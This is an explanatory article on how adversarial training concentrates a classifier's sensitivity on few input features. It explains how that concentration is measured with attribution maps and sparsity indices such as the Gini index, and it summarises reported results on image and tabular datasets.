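# Feature concentration in adversarially robust neural networks: what it is, how it is measured and whether it makes local dimensionality reduction feasible

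## What does it mean for a network to concentrate on few input features?

Feature concentration is the degree to which a trained model's output depends on a small share of its inputs. An image classifier receives a photograph as a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour, and returns a score for each possible class. Every number can in principle change every score, but some change a score far more than others do, and this imbalance is sharper in some networks than in others. Researchers have reported feature concentration mainly in networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs.

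### One altered photograph

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it is nearly identical to one the network classifies correctly. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made one for the image classifier GoogLeNet from a photograph in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They changed every number in the photograph by 0.007, raising some and lowering others. On GoogLeNet's scale, that is the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces both pictures with GoogLeNet's answers, "panda" for the original and "gibbon" for the changed version.

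The pattern of ups and downs comes from a derivative. Write L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that is large when a network with weights θ gives input x a low score for its correct label y. The change is

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

The sign of the derivative with respect to each input number shows whether raising or lowering that number increases the loss. The method changes all the numbers at once by ε, each in the direction that increases the loss, and needs only one gradient computation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method is designed for speed and that a smaller harmful change may well exist.

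Goodfellow and his co-authors used a linear model to explain why such a small change matters. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, the change above shifts the sum by εmn. With 100,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, each input contributes only 0.00007, yet the total shift is 7. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel and typically shift the sum by about 0.02. The harm comes from many tiny effects adding up in the same direction, which matters for any proposal to ignore inputs with small effects.

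The perturbation budget, ε, limits the size of the change, which depends on the norm used to measure it. A change of (0.3, 0, −0.4) to three inputs has an ℓ∞ norm (the largest absolute entry) of 0.4, an ℓ2 norm (the Euclidean length) of 0.5, an ℓ1 norm (the sum of absolute entries) of 0.7 and an ℓ0 norm (the number of non-zero entries) of 2. An ℓ∞ budget therefore lets an attacker alter every input slightly, while an ℓ0 budget allows changes of any size to a few inputs. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derives the exact worst-case change for logistic regression, a linear model that converts a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the worst change moves every input with a non-zero weight by the full ε, however small that weight is. Under an ℓ2 budget, it moves each input in proportion to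 its weight.

### Adversarial training

The standard remedy is to train on the altered inputs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right],$$

where S is the set of changes the budget permits, for instance all δ with ℓ∞ norm at most ε, and the expectation runs over the examples in the data.

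The inner step, the maximum, is an attack that keeps the network's weights fixed and searches for the permitted change that raises the loss most. Mądry and his co-authors used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts somewhere inside the budget and repeatedly moves each input number a small distance in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any number that is now more than ε from its original value. The outer step, the minimum, is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered example. The attack then has to start again because the network has changed. This process produces a robust model, whereas a standard model is trained using only the outer step, on unaltered data.

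PGD is not guaranteed to find the maximum in the inner search, so a small loss does not prove that no permitted change fools the network. Mądry and his co-authors restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that much worse changes are rare but, as they acknowledged, it does not rule out an isolated one. Alternating between the two steps may also fail to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) treated attacker and classifier as players in a zero-sum game and proved that alternating best responses may not converge even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique, robust pure equilibrium. A "robust model" in an experiment is therefore the output of a particular training procedure and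 need not be the solution of the formula.

Such a model is not fully robust either. Chen, Dong and Xie (2023) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on 100 classes of ImageNet in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*. Adversarial training raised its accuracy on attacked images from 0% to 33.28% but lowered it on unaltered images from 87.32% to 70.74%.

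Training on worst-case changes makes a network more robust to adversarial examples than training on random ones. On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors trained one network with random changes of ±ε to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced a similar network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

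### Scoring each input

Any claim about concentration needs a score for every input. The simplest is the input gradient. If F(x) is the network's score for one class, "panda" say, then

$$\nabla F(x) = \left( \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_1}, \ldots, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_n} \right),$$

and the i-th entry is the rate at which the score changes when input i moves and the rest stay put. The attack on the photograph used the same kind of derivative, taken of the loss instead of a class score.

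A gradient describes infinitesimal changes at one point, and this can mislead. Suppose a score rises with a single input until that input reaches 1 and stays flat afterwards. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, though the input is the whole reason for the score. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, deal with this by averaging along a path. One picks a baseline u, such as an all-black image, and computes

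$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - u_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(u + \alpha (x - u)\big) \, d\alpha .$$

The attribution of feature i is the average of the i-th derivative along the straight line from the baseline u to the input x, multiplied by the change in feature i between the two. In practice, one averages over evenly spaced points on the line. In the example of the flat score, with a baseline of 0, the average derivative is one half and the feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, the full rise in the score. The attributions of all features add up to F(x) − F(u).

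With a black baseline, integrated gradients give every black pixel an attribution of exactly zero because it does not differ from the baseline, even if brightening it would change the score strongly. Most pixels in an image of a digit on a black background therefore get zero, whatever the network. The input gradient has no such built-in zeros. The two methods measure different things, and a network can look more concentrated by one than by the other.

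An input gradient can also shrink without becoming more concentrated. Chen and his co-authors added up the absolute values of the gradient's entries and found that the total for their adversarially trained ImageNet network was about 2% of the standard network's. That is a large drop in overall sensitivity, but if every entry had shrunk to 2% of its former value, concentration would be unchanged, because each entry would still make up the same share of the total. Measures of concentration, such as the Gini index of inequality, depend only on these shares.

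### Three meanings of "feature"

In work on adversarial training, "feature" may mean an input coordinate, a pattern in the data or an internal part of the network, and findings about one do not apply to another.

An input feature is one coordinate of the model's input, such as a pixel value or a column in a table of loan applications. Elsewhere, "feature" means a pattern that helps predict the label, such as the texture of fur, which may involve thousands of pixels. Balcan and colleagues use the word this way when they contrast "robust" and "non-robust" features, meaning patterns that do or do not remain predictive under attack. A network could rely on a single such pattern and still respond to every pixel.

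"Feature" can also mean a unit inside the network. In a convolutional network, a "feature map" is a grid of intermediate values computed from the image. *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs* (2022) reports that these maps are more densely active and more redundant in robust models than in ordinary ones, which is, if anything, evidence against concentration. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), however, reports fewer active features in an adversarially trained model on two language tasks. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into many units, only a few of which are active at a time. The two results do not contradict each other because they concern different kinds of units, and neither is a count of input features.

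Feature concentration is about input coordinates. From here on, "feature" by itself means an input feature, and "internal feature" means a feature inside the network.

### The term and its relatives

The phrase "feature-concentration" goes back to the October 2018 version of the paper by Chalasani and his co-authors. That version was about logistic regression and was aimed less at images than at tabular data, including advertising data with hundreds of thousands of sparse categorical features. The goal was to make models "concentrated" without making them less accurate on unaltered data, partly because concentrated models are smaller and easier to explain.

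They illustrated the effect with two features whose correlations with the label are 0.4 and 0.002. Under adversarial training with ε = 0.1, a small positive weight on the strong feature tends to survive or grow, while a positive weight on the weak one tends to shrink towards zero. When this happens across a large table, the model ends up relying on the strong features. In the later version of the paper, which extends the work to deep image networks, they write of "sparse" attributions and "concise" explanations.

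*Inequality phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, ICLR 2023) similarly reported that a few features dominate the predictions of adversarially trained models. Chalasani and his co-authors had presented this kind of concentration as brevity, but the later paper treated it as a form of dependence and therefore a weakness. Chen, Dong and Xie adopted both the term "inequality phenomenon" and the concern.

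In *AGAIN*, Yin, Yao and colleagues (2023) blamed a "smaller attribution span" for the gap between a network's robustness on training images and on new ones. Their measure is further removed from the original idea. They took a class activation map, a coarse picture of which image regions support a class, from the second-last layer of the network and measured the share of the map above half its maximum. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the average share was 54.86% in the standard model and 51.80% in the robust one. The difference is modest, and it concerns the extent of regions on an internal map, where a region can be wide even if only a few pixels inside it matter.

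### One input or a whole dataset

All of these measurements can describe a single input or a collection of inputs. In 2018, Chalasani and his co-authors distinguished between asking which features are responsible for the output on a specific input and asking how important each feature is in aggregate over a dataset. Answering the first question would help explain why a bank refused a particular loan, while answering the second would help identify useless columns to delete from the table.

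Concentration at individual inputs can differ greatly from concentration across the dataset. For example, a network whose score depends on ten pixels in every image, but a different ten each time, is highly concentrated at each input, yet it may use every pixel across the dataset. This cannot happen with gradients in logistic regression, because the input gradient is always the weight vector multiplied by some number, so each feature's share is the same at every input. A deep network has no fixed weight for each input feature, so strong concentration at each of a thousand images does not establish that the same few features matter in all of them.

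Chen and his co-authors, following Duan and colleagues, distinguish "global" from "regional" inequality, but measure both on a single image's attribution map. Global inequality is the inequality among all the map's entries, and regional inequality is the inequality among the sums of entries within square blocks. In what follows, "global" instead means across a dataset, and "local" means at or near one input.

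### What a local description would offer

If a network's behaviour near one input depended on only a few features, one could hold the rest fixed and study the network there as a function of those few. This is local dimensionality reduction. One could then plot the score, fit a simple formula to it or search the neighbourhood exhaustively, none of which is feasible with 100,000 inputs. How many features are manageable depends on the task. An exhaustive search over three features at ten values each covers a thousand cases, which a computer can check quickly. With twenty features there are 10²⁰ cases, too many to check, but one can still fit a simple formula to twenty variables.

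Concentration at a point makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. The ranking of the features has to hold throughout the neighbourhood, and the combined effect of the neglected features has to stay small. Suppose ten features account for 90% of the absolute input gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, moving all the other features together in the worst direction can still produce a tenth of the largest change that the gradient predicts, which may be enough to alter the label.

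Dimensionality reduction does not strictly require concentration, because a function can depend on many inputs while varying along only a few directions in the input space. For example, a score equal to an image's average brightness depends equally on every pixel but varies along only one direction. The advantage of concentration is that the variables kept are actual pixels or columns, which a person can inspect and change one at a time.

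A similar-sounding quantity, local intrinsic dimensionality, concerns something else: how data points are spread around a given point. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, explain it by the growth of a ball. If doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours inside by eight, the data there are three-dimensional, since 2³ = 8. To estimate it they use the distances r₁ to r_k from the point to its k nearest neighbours:

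$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left( \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \frac{r_i}{r_k} \right)^{-1}.$$

The formula for local intrinsic dimensionality contains no derivative of a model. Ma et al. used it to detect adversarial examples, which tend to lie where the estimate is high. In one illustration, it was about 4.36 for an adversarial example and 1.53 for a normal one. They also applied it to a network's internal activations, where the distances depend on the network, but it still describes how points are spread. Two networks trained on the same photographs have the same local intrinsic dimensionality in the input space, even if one network's scores respond to ten pixels and the other's respond to all of them.

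## How is feature concentration measured?

Estimating local intrinsic dimensionality takes only data points. Measuring feature concentration takes a model's scores for the features of an input, such as the entries of an input gradient, and condenses them into one number. Write $s_i$ for the absolute value of feature i's score, d for the number of features, and

$$p_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

for the feature's share of the total. The scores (0, 0, 1, 9), with shares of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9, are few enough to work through by hand.

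### The Gini index

Economists use the Gini index to describe how unequally a population holds its wealth. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, recommend it for any list of scores. Sort the shares from smallest to largest, so that $p_{(1)} \le \dots \le p_{(d)}$. Then

$$G = 1 - 2 \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_{(i)} \, \frac{d - i + \tfrac{1}{2}}{d}.$$

The largest share has the smallest multiplier, so G rises as the total gathers at the top of the list. With four features the multipliers are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which gives

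$$G = 1 - 2\,(0.1 \times 0.375 + 0.9 \times 0.125) = 0.70.$$

Four equal scores give 0. A single non-zero score out of four gives 0.75, the maximum for four features. The maximum for d features is 1 − 1/d.

G is also twice the area between the diagonal of a graph and a curve. The curve plots the features' cumulative share of the total score against the fraction of features counted, starting from the smallest score. It follows the diagonal if all scores are equal and falls below it otherwise.

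### Measures that return a number of features

The Gini index has no units. Someone who wants to know how many pixels to keep needs a count, and the most direct is k90, the smallest number of features that together hold 90% of the total:

$$k_{90} = \min \Big\{ k : \text{the } k \text{ largest shares add up to at least } 0.9 \Big\}.$$

For (0, 0, 1, 9), the count is 1 at a threshold of 90%, because the largest score alone holds exactly 90% of the total. At 95%, the count is 2. Such jumps are common in short lists, but the choice of threshold matters in long ones too. A cruder method counts every non-zero score. Hurley and Rickard consider this unsuitable for most practical purposes because a tiny score counts as much as a large one.

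Entropy needs no threshold. It is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where a share of zero contributes nothing. If k features share everything equally, H = ln k, so exp(H) turns entropy back into a number of features. In the example H is 0.325 and exp(H) is about 1.38. Papers differ in what they put into this formula. Hurley and Rickard compute Shannon entropy from squared scores, which would give 1.07 here, so two entropies are comparable only if both start from the same kind of share.

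The participation ratio is the squared sum of the scores divided by the sum of their squares:

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

In the example, the participation ratio is 100/82, or about 1.22. Squaring gives large scores more influence, so the participation ratio never exceeds exp(H), which never exceeds the number of non-zero scores.

The participation ratio also relates a model's total sensitivity to the effect of random noise on its score. Near one input, the score can be treated as linear, with gradient entries $w_i$. Chen and colleagues show that adding independent random noise of variance σ² to every feature then gives the score a variance of σ² times the sum of the squared entries. This equals σ² times the squared total sensitivity, divided by the participation ratio, so for a fixed total, a lower ratio means a noisier score. The worst-case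 change under an ℓ∞ budget depends only on the total.

| Scores | Gini index | k90 | exp(H) | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 9 | 0.70 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1, 9 and four more zeros | 0.85 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 0, 0, 1, 9 twice over | 0.70 | 2 | 2.77 | 2.44 |
| 20 equal scores and 80 zeros | 0.80 | 18 | 20 | 20 |
| One score with 81% of the total, 99 equal scores | 0.80 | 48 | 3.9 | 1.5 |

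### Why the Gini index is so common

Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six properties they thought such a measure should have. The measure should fall when part of a larger score is moved to a smaller one. For example, changing (0, 0, 1, 9) to (0, 0, 2, 8) lowers G from 0.70 to 0.65. It should also fall when the same amount is added to every score, and adding 1 to each score in the first list lowers G to 0.50. Multiplying every score by a constant or duplicating the whole list should leave the measure unchanged. Appending zeros should raise it, and so should increasing one score further once that score is large enough. Only the Gini index had all six properties, and Chalasani and colleagues cite this comparison when they adopt the index for attributions.

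Hurley and Rickard's comparison includes the ratio of the ℓ2 norm to the ℓ1 norm, which becomes the participation ratio when squared and inverted. The participation ratio lacks two of the properties, because duplicating the list doubles it and appending zeros does not change it. Hurley and Rickard also say it fails the property about adding a constant, but this looks like an algebra error. Adding 1 to each score in the example raises the participation ratio from 1.22 to 1.85, which is the loss of concentration the property requires. Their table also lists the Hoyer measure as having this property, and for lists of a fixed length that measure is only a rescaling of the same ratio.

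Whether those two properties are desirable depends on the purpose. Hurley and Rickard concede that invariance under duplication is debatable in some applications. Neither property suits someone who wants to study a network through a handful of its inputs. Duplicating every feature a model relies on doubles the number to track but leaves the Gini index unchanged, while adding a thousand pixels with no influence raises the index without making the task easier.

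### A share of features, not a number

The Gini index takes a simple form when k of the d features share everything equally and the rest have none. The k features occupy the last places in the sorted list, each with a share of 1/k. Their multipliers, from the last place backwards, are 1/(2d), 3/(2d), 5/(2d) and so on up to (2k − 1)/(2d). The first k odd numbers add up to k², so

$$G = 1 - 2 \cdot \frac{1}{k} \cdot \frac{k^2}{2d} = 1 - \frac{k}{d}.$$

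A Gini index of 0.9 thus corresponds to a tenth of the features. That is two columns in a 20-column table, which a person can easily examine, but 10,000 inputs in an image with 100,000.

If ten equally important features carried everything in that image, the index would be 0.9999, and if a thousand did, it would be 0.99. Both values look like nearly complete concentration, but only the ten-feature case would make a local study by hand practical. Rounding is also a problem, because with 100,000 inputs a difference of 0.001 in the index amounts to 100 equally important features. Multiplying 1 − G by d gives the number of equally important features that would produce the same index, but this number may be far from the k90 of the actual scores.

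The last two rows of the table show how far the measures can disagree. In the first list, 20 of 100 features have 5% of the total each. In the second, one feature has 81% and the other 99 share the remaining 19% equally. Both lists have a Gini index of 0.80, because their curves have different shapes but enclose the same area with the diagonal. Covering 90% of the total takes 18 features in the first list and 48 in the second, where each feature after the dominant one adds only about 0.2%. The second list is therefore less concentrated by k90 but much more concentrated by the participation ratio, which is 1.5 for the second list and 20 for the first.

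Neither ranking is wrong. Someone looking for a single decisive pixel would prefer the list with the dominant score, while someone who wants a small set that leaves little out would prefer the 20 equal scores. If both lists have the same total, the variance that random noise causes in the score is about 13 times larger for the list with the dominant feature. Chen and colleagues prove that a single transfer from a larger score to a smaller one lowers both the Gini index and the noise variance. This does not imply that two maps with equal Gini indices are equally sensitive to noise. The full curve, or at least k90 alongside the Gini index, describes a map much better than the Gini index alone.

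### When important pixels lie together

None of these measures depends on where the features are. Shuffling the pixels of an attribution map doesn't change any of the measures, although a person would interpret a map with one bright patch very differently from one with bright specks all over.

The regional Gini index depends on where the high scores are, because it compares the sums of scores in square blocks, while the global index compares individual pixels. Consider a 4 × 4 map in which four pixels have equal scores and the other twelve have zero. The global index is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75 wherever the four pixels are. With 2 × 2 blocks, the regional index is 0.75 if all four are in the same block and 0 if each block has one.

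If a network spreads its sensitivity from one pixel over neighbouring pixels in the same block, the global index falls and the regional index stays the same. Chen and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a robust network to align its input gradients with those of a standard network. On their ImageNet images, the method lowered the global index by about a quarter and the regional index by only about 6%. They concluded that more pixels had become important but that these pixels still lay in a few regions.

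If the scores are absolute values and the blocks are of equal size, the regional index cannot exceed the global one. Replacing each score with its block's average only moves amounts from larger scores to smaller ones, which cannot raise the index. A lower regional value therefore does not by itself show that the high scores are spread out, and comparing models at the same block size is more informative than comparing one model's regional and global indices. The regional index also depends on the grid's position. If the cluster in the 4 × 4 map is in the centre, the grid cuts it into four and the regional index drops from 0.75 to 0, even though the pixels are as close together as before. Trying several block sizes and shifting the grid guards against this.

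In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with adversarially trained versions of it. They scored each pixel by covering a patch around it and measuring how much worse the image then matched a representation predicted from a viewer's brain activity. The scores formed a map for each image. They divided each map's entropy by its maximum, ln d, and the result averaged about 0.99 for every model. When they pooled the maps to coarser resolutions, however, the entropy fell for the robust versions and stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP.

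Two things probably contributed to the uniform 0.99. Dividing by ln d compresses the scale. If half of 10,000 pixels share all the importance equally, the normalised entropy is still 0.92, and if a tenth of them do, it is 0.75. Bok and colleagues also added up the results for patches up to 65 pixels wide. A patch of that size covers an important pixel even when its centre is some distance away, so one important pixel raises the scores of many others. The average Gini indices of the same maps are low, between 0.23 and 0.28, perhaps for the same reason, and one should not compare them with values from gradient maps.

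### Choices that change the answer

The choice of attribution method can matter more than the choice of model. For a network with a single layer, Chalasani and colleagues give integrated gradients in closed form:

$$IG_i(x) = \big[F(x) - F(u)\big] \, \frac{(x_i - u_i)\, w_i}{\sum_j (x_j - u_j)\, w_j}.$$

Suppose such a model adds up four pixels, each with weight 1, and the image has brightness values (0, 0, 1, 9) on a scale where 0 is black and 9 is white. The input gradient is (1, 1, 1, 1), with a Gini index of 0. Integrated gradients with a black baseline are (0, 0, 1, 9), with an index of 0.70. The index falls to 0.21 with a uniform baseline of 3 and to 0.27 with a white baseline, where the brightest pixel gets zero attribution. The 0.70 reflects the unequal pixel brightnesses, which enter the attribution through the factor $x_i - u_i$.

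Even similar methods can give different results. Chalasani and colleagues also used DeepSHAP, which passes differences from a baseline back through the layers of a network. For logistic regression, its average Gini indices were practically identical to those of integrated gradients. For deep networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the gap between the robust and the standard model was 0.06 with integrated gradients and 0.08 with DeepSHAP.

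When an input is mostly zeros, the Gini index can be high whatever the network. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives black pixels an attribution of zero, and if at most k of d attributions can differ from zero, the Gini index G is at least 1 − k/d. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, so if 150 of them are not black, any network scores at least 0.81. Tabular data can have the same problem. Chalasani and colleagues encoded the 22 categorical features of the Mushroom dataset as 120 columns of zeros and ones, with at most 22 ones per row. With an all-zero baseline, G is then at least 0.82, even for a model that weights every column equally.

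To account for the floor, they subtracted the standard model's Gini index from the robust model's for each test example, then averaged the differences. This removes the floor but not the compression above it. The index for a Mushroom row can vary by only about 0.17 between its floor and its maximum of 0.99, so an improvement of 0.06 there means more than it would where the index can range over nearly the whole scale. Computing the index over the non-zero features alone multiplies 1 − G by d/k and restores the full range, but it measures concentration only among those features.

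An attribution is negative when a feature counts against the class, but the Gini formula assumes that no score is negative. For the signed scores (−4, 0, 1, 4) it returns 6.25, although the index should not exceed 1. Absolute values give 0.42. Setting the negative score to zero gives a higher value, 0.65, because this removes one of the two strongest attributions. Chalasani and colleagues take absolute values, which is sensible when measuring how much the output depends on each feature, in either direction.

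A colour image has three inputs per pixel, but most maps show one value per pixel. Suppose the derivatives for red, green and blue are (3, −3, 0) at one pixel and (1, 1, 1) at another. Summing them with their signs gives 0 and 3, so the pixel with the stronger responses disappears from the map. Summing absolute values gives 6 and 3. Merging channels also divides d by three and, like summing over blocks, never raises the Gini index of absolute scores. A reported k90 needs a note saying whether it counts pixels or inputs.

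**Resolution.** Enlarging an attribution map by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 square leaves the Gini index unchanged but quadruples k90, exp(H) and the participation ratio. Adding a border of zeros around the map raises the Gini index and leaves the other three measures unchanged. Real changes of resolution are more complicated, since a network for larger images is a different network with different gradients. But comparisons between datasets with different image sizes include both effects, regardless of any difference in training.

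Averaging the Gini indices of many maps is not the same as taking the Gini index of their average map. Two images with scores (0, 0, 1, 9) and (9, 1, 0, 0) each have an index of 0.70, but their average map has an index of 0.40. The average index describes concentration at single inputs, while the index of the average map comes closer to describing concentration across the dataset. An average can also hide a wide spread. In the maps that Bok and colleagues made for one of their participants, the index ranged from 0.08 to 0.42 across images for standard CLIP and from 0.05 to 0.63 for one of the robust versions, although the two averages differed by less than 0.02.

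### Checking the scores by altering features

A concentrated attribution map is evidence about a model only if the attributions are right, and *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is usually no ground truth to check them against. Editing the map can also easily increase concentration without changing the model. For example, setting every score but the largest to zero turns (0, 0, 1, 9) into (0, 0, 0, 9) and raises the Gini index to its maximum. *Structured Gradient based Interpretations via Norm Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, 2024) changes the training instead, because sparsifying a map afterwards makes it less faithful to the plain gradient map. But even a map that matches the gradient can mislead about larger changes to the input.

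The usual check is to remove features and watch the output. Kiourti and colleagues describe a version under the name of fidelity. It picks many sets S of features, all of the same size, replaces the features in each set with baseline values and computes a correlation across the sets:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S \left( \sum_{i \in S} A_i(x), \; F(x) - F(x_{S \to u}) \right).$$

Here $A_i(x)$ is the attribution of feature i, and $x_{S \to u}$ is the input with the features in S set to the baseline u. A high correlation means that removing sets with larger total attributions tends to lower the score more. For the model that adds up four pixels, integrated gradients with a black baseline achieve a perfect correlation, since removing any set lowers the score by exactly the sum of its attributions. The input gradient gives every pair of pixels the same total of 2, although removing a pair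 can lower the score by anything from 0 to 10. The input gradient does correctly measure how the score responds to a small change in each pixel.

Removing features one at a time can miss features that matter, because one feature may make up for the loss of another. For example, suppose a score is $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ and both inputs are 1. Removing either input leaves the score at 1, so neither appears to matter, but removing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline assign one half to each input, and these add up to the drop of 1 from removing both.

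The replacement value can affect the result as much as the choice of features. Following Duan and colleagues, Chen and colleagues covered the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet images with patches of a single colour. Their robust network misclassified about 11% of the images with grey patches, 32% with black and 41% with white. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, adding black patches to the training images cut the robust network's error under black patches from 40% to 13% but left its error under white patches at about 41%. It hardly changed the Gini index of the attributions. A large drop in accuracy may therefore be due partly to the loss of what the patch covers and partly to the patch being absent from the training images.

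Retraining a network on the altered images makes them part of its training data, but the result then depends on how much the remaining pixels reveal about the label, and the new network may use pixels that the original one never used. Repeating the test on the original network with several replacement values avoids these problems. The attributions are more credible if the ranking of the features holds under all of the values.

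The size of the alteration must also fit the claim. In the noise version of the test, Chen and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the important pixels, a far larger change than the 8/255 allowed in their adversarial training. This shows how a network performs when it loses those pixels. Testing a claim about a network's behaviour near one input requires alterations that stay near that input, including joint changes to all the low-scoring features.

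## Are adversarially trained networks more concentrated than standard ones?

Adversarially trained networks are more concentrated than standard ones, as measured by the Gini index of their attribution maps. Between them, Chalasani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues report the index for eight datasets, and the robust model was more concentrated than the standard model on all eight. The difference ranges from 0.04 to 0.39, depending on the dataset and the attribution method. These comparisons show how a model's sensitivity is divided among its inputs, but not whether one can ignore the inputs with small shares.

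### Tables and small images

Chalasani and colleagues compared each robust model with a standard model and with a standard model trained under ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and drives many of them to zero. ℓ1 regularisation is a natural benchmark because it is a traditional way to make a model sparse. They used logistic regression for the two tabular datasets, a small convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a much larger wide residual network for CIFAR-10.

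The table shows how much each method raised the average Gini index of integrated gradients above the standard model's, and how much it lowered accuracy on unaltered test data. Perturbation budgets for images are on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget | Gini gain, adversarial training | Accuracy lost | Gini gain, ℓ1 regularisation | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
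| MNIST | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.7% | 0.008 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/255 | 0.081 | 0.57% | 0.022 | 1.51% |
| Mushroom | 0.1 | 0.06 | 2.5% | 0.06 | 2.6% |
| Spambase | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.9% | 0.15 | 0.1% |

On the image datasets, adversarial training raised the Gini index about four to fifteen times as much as ℓ1 regularisation did. The clearest case is CIFAR-10, where the regularised network lost more accuracy than the robust one and its index still rose less. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST the regularised network lost less accuracy than the robust one, so a stronger penalty might have concentrated it further. But Chalasani and colleagues also plotted accuracy against the Gini index for different adversarial budgets and penalty strengths. Adversarial training gave the better trade-off on all four datasets they plotted.

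The two methods nearly tie on the tabular data. Logistic regression has one weight per feature, so setting a weight to zero removes that feature from the attributions. In a deep network, a zero weight removes only one connection, and the pixel still affects the output through many others. A penalty can therefore make a deep network's weights sparse without making its attributions sparse. Adversarial training probably does more to a deep network than remove weights.

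Spambase describes each of 4,601 emails by 57 numbers, so its gain of 0.17 is equivalent to about ten fewer equally important features. Chalasani and colleagues also averaged the absolute attribution of each feature over the test set. The robust model had far fewer features with a noticeable average, and in the Mushroom data several features that influenced the standard model had almost no effect on the robust one. In these two tabular datasets, the concentration therefore holds across the whole dataset, as one would expect of a model with fixed weights. The image results measure concentration only at single inputs.

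In the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST comparisons, the robust networks trained for 100,000 steps and the standard ones for 25,000, so longer training could explain some of the difference in concentration. On CIFAR-10, every network trained for 70,000 steps, and the gain was larger than on either of the other image datasets.

### Larger images, larger differences

Chen and colleagues followed up the "inequality phenomenon" of Duan and colleagues, using a budget of 8/255. They trained pairs of ResNet-18s, one standard and one robust, for the same number of epochs on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) and their 100-class subset of ImageNet (ImageNet-100). For CIFAR-10 they used a pair of larger ResNet-50s that another group had released. Each cell below gives the standard network's Gini index and then the robust network's. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages the input gradient over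 several noisy copies of the image.

| Dataset | Integrated gradients | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Input gradient, summed over blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.615 → 0.719 | 0.532 → 0.737 | 0.593 → 0.889 | 0.337 → 0.592 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.611 → 0.672 | 0.530 → 0.666 | 0.388 → 0.640 | 0.342 → 0.527 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.609 → 0.650 | 0.501 → 0.578 | 0.452 → 0.674 | 0.273 → 0.396 |
| ImageNet-100 | 0.633 → 0.936 | 0.544 → 0.933 | 0.564 → 0.941 | 0.328 → 0.565 |

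They also tried input × gradient, which multiplies each entry of the gradient by the pixel's value, and GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image. Across five methods and four datasets, the robust network has the higher index in all 20 comparisons and the higher block sum in all 20.

The size of the increase in concentration depends on the dataset. With integrated gradients, the increase on CIFAR-100 is equivalent to going from 39% of the pixels sharing the total attribution equally to 33%, or from about 398 pixels to 336. On ImageNet-100, the equivalent share falls from 37% to 6%. Even 6% is a lot of pixels, about 3,200 at the usual ImageNet resolution of 224 × 224 with one score per pixel.

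Chen and colleagues conjecture that the small images show so little concentration because shrinking photographs removes some of it. The differences between block sums are about as large on the small-image datasets as on ImageNet-100, so the additional concentration on ImageNet-100 must lie within blocks, between one pixel and its neighbours. People usually make low-resolution datasets by shrinking larger photographs, which merges neighbouring pixels and would remove this fine-grained inequality.

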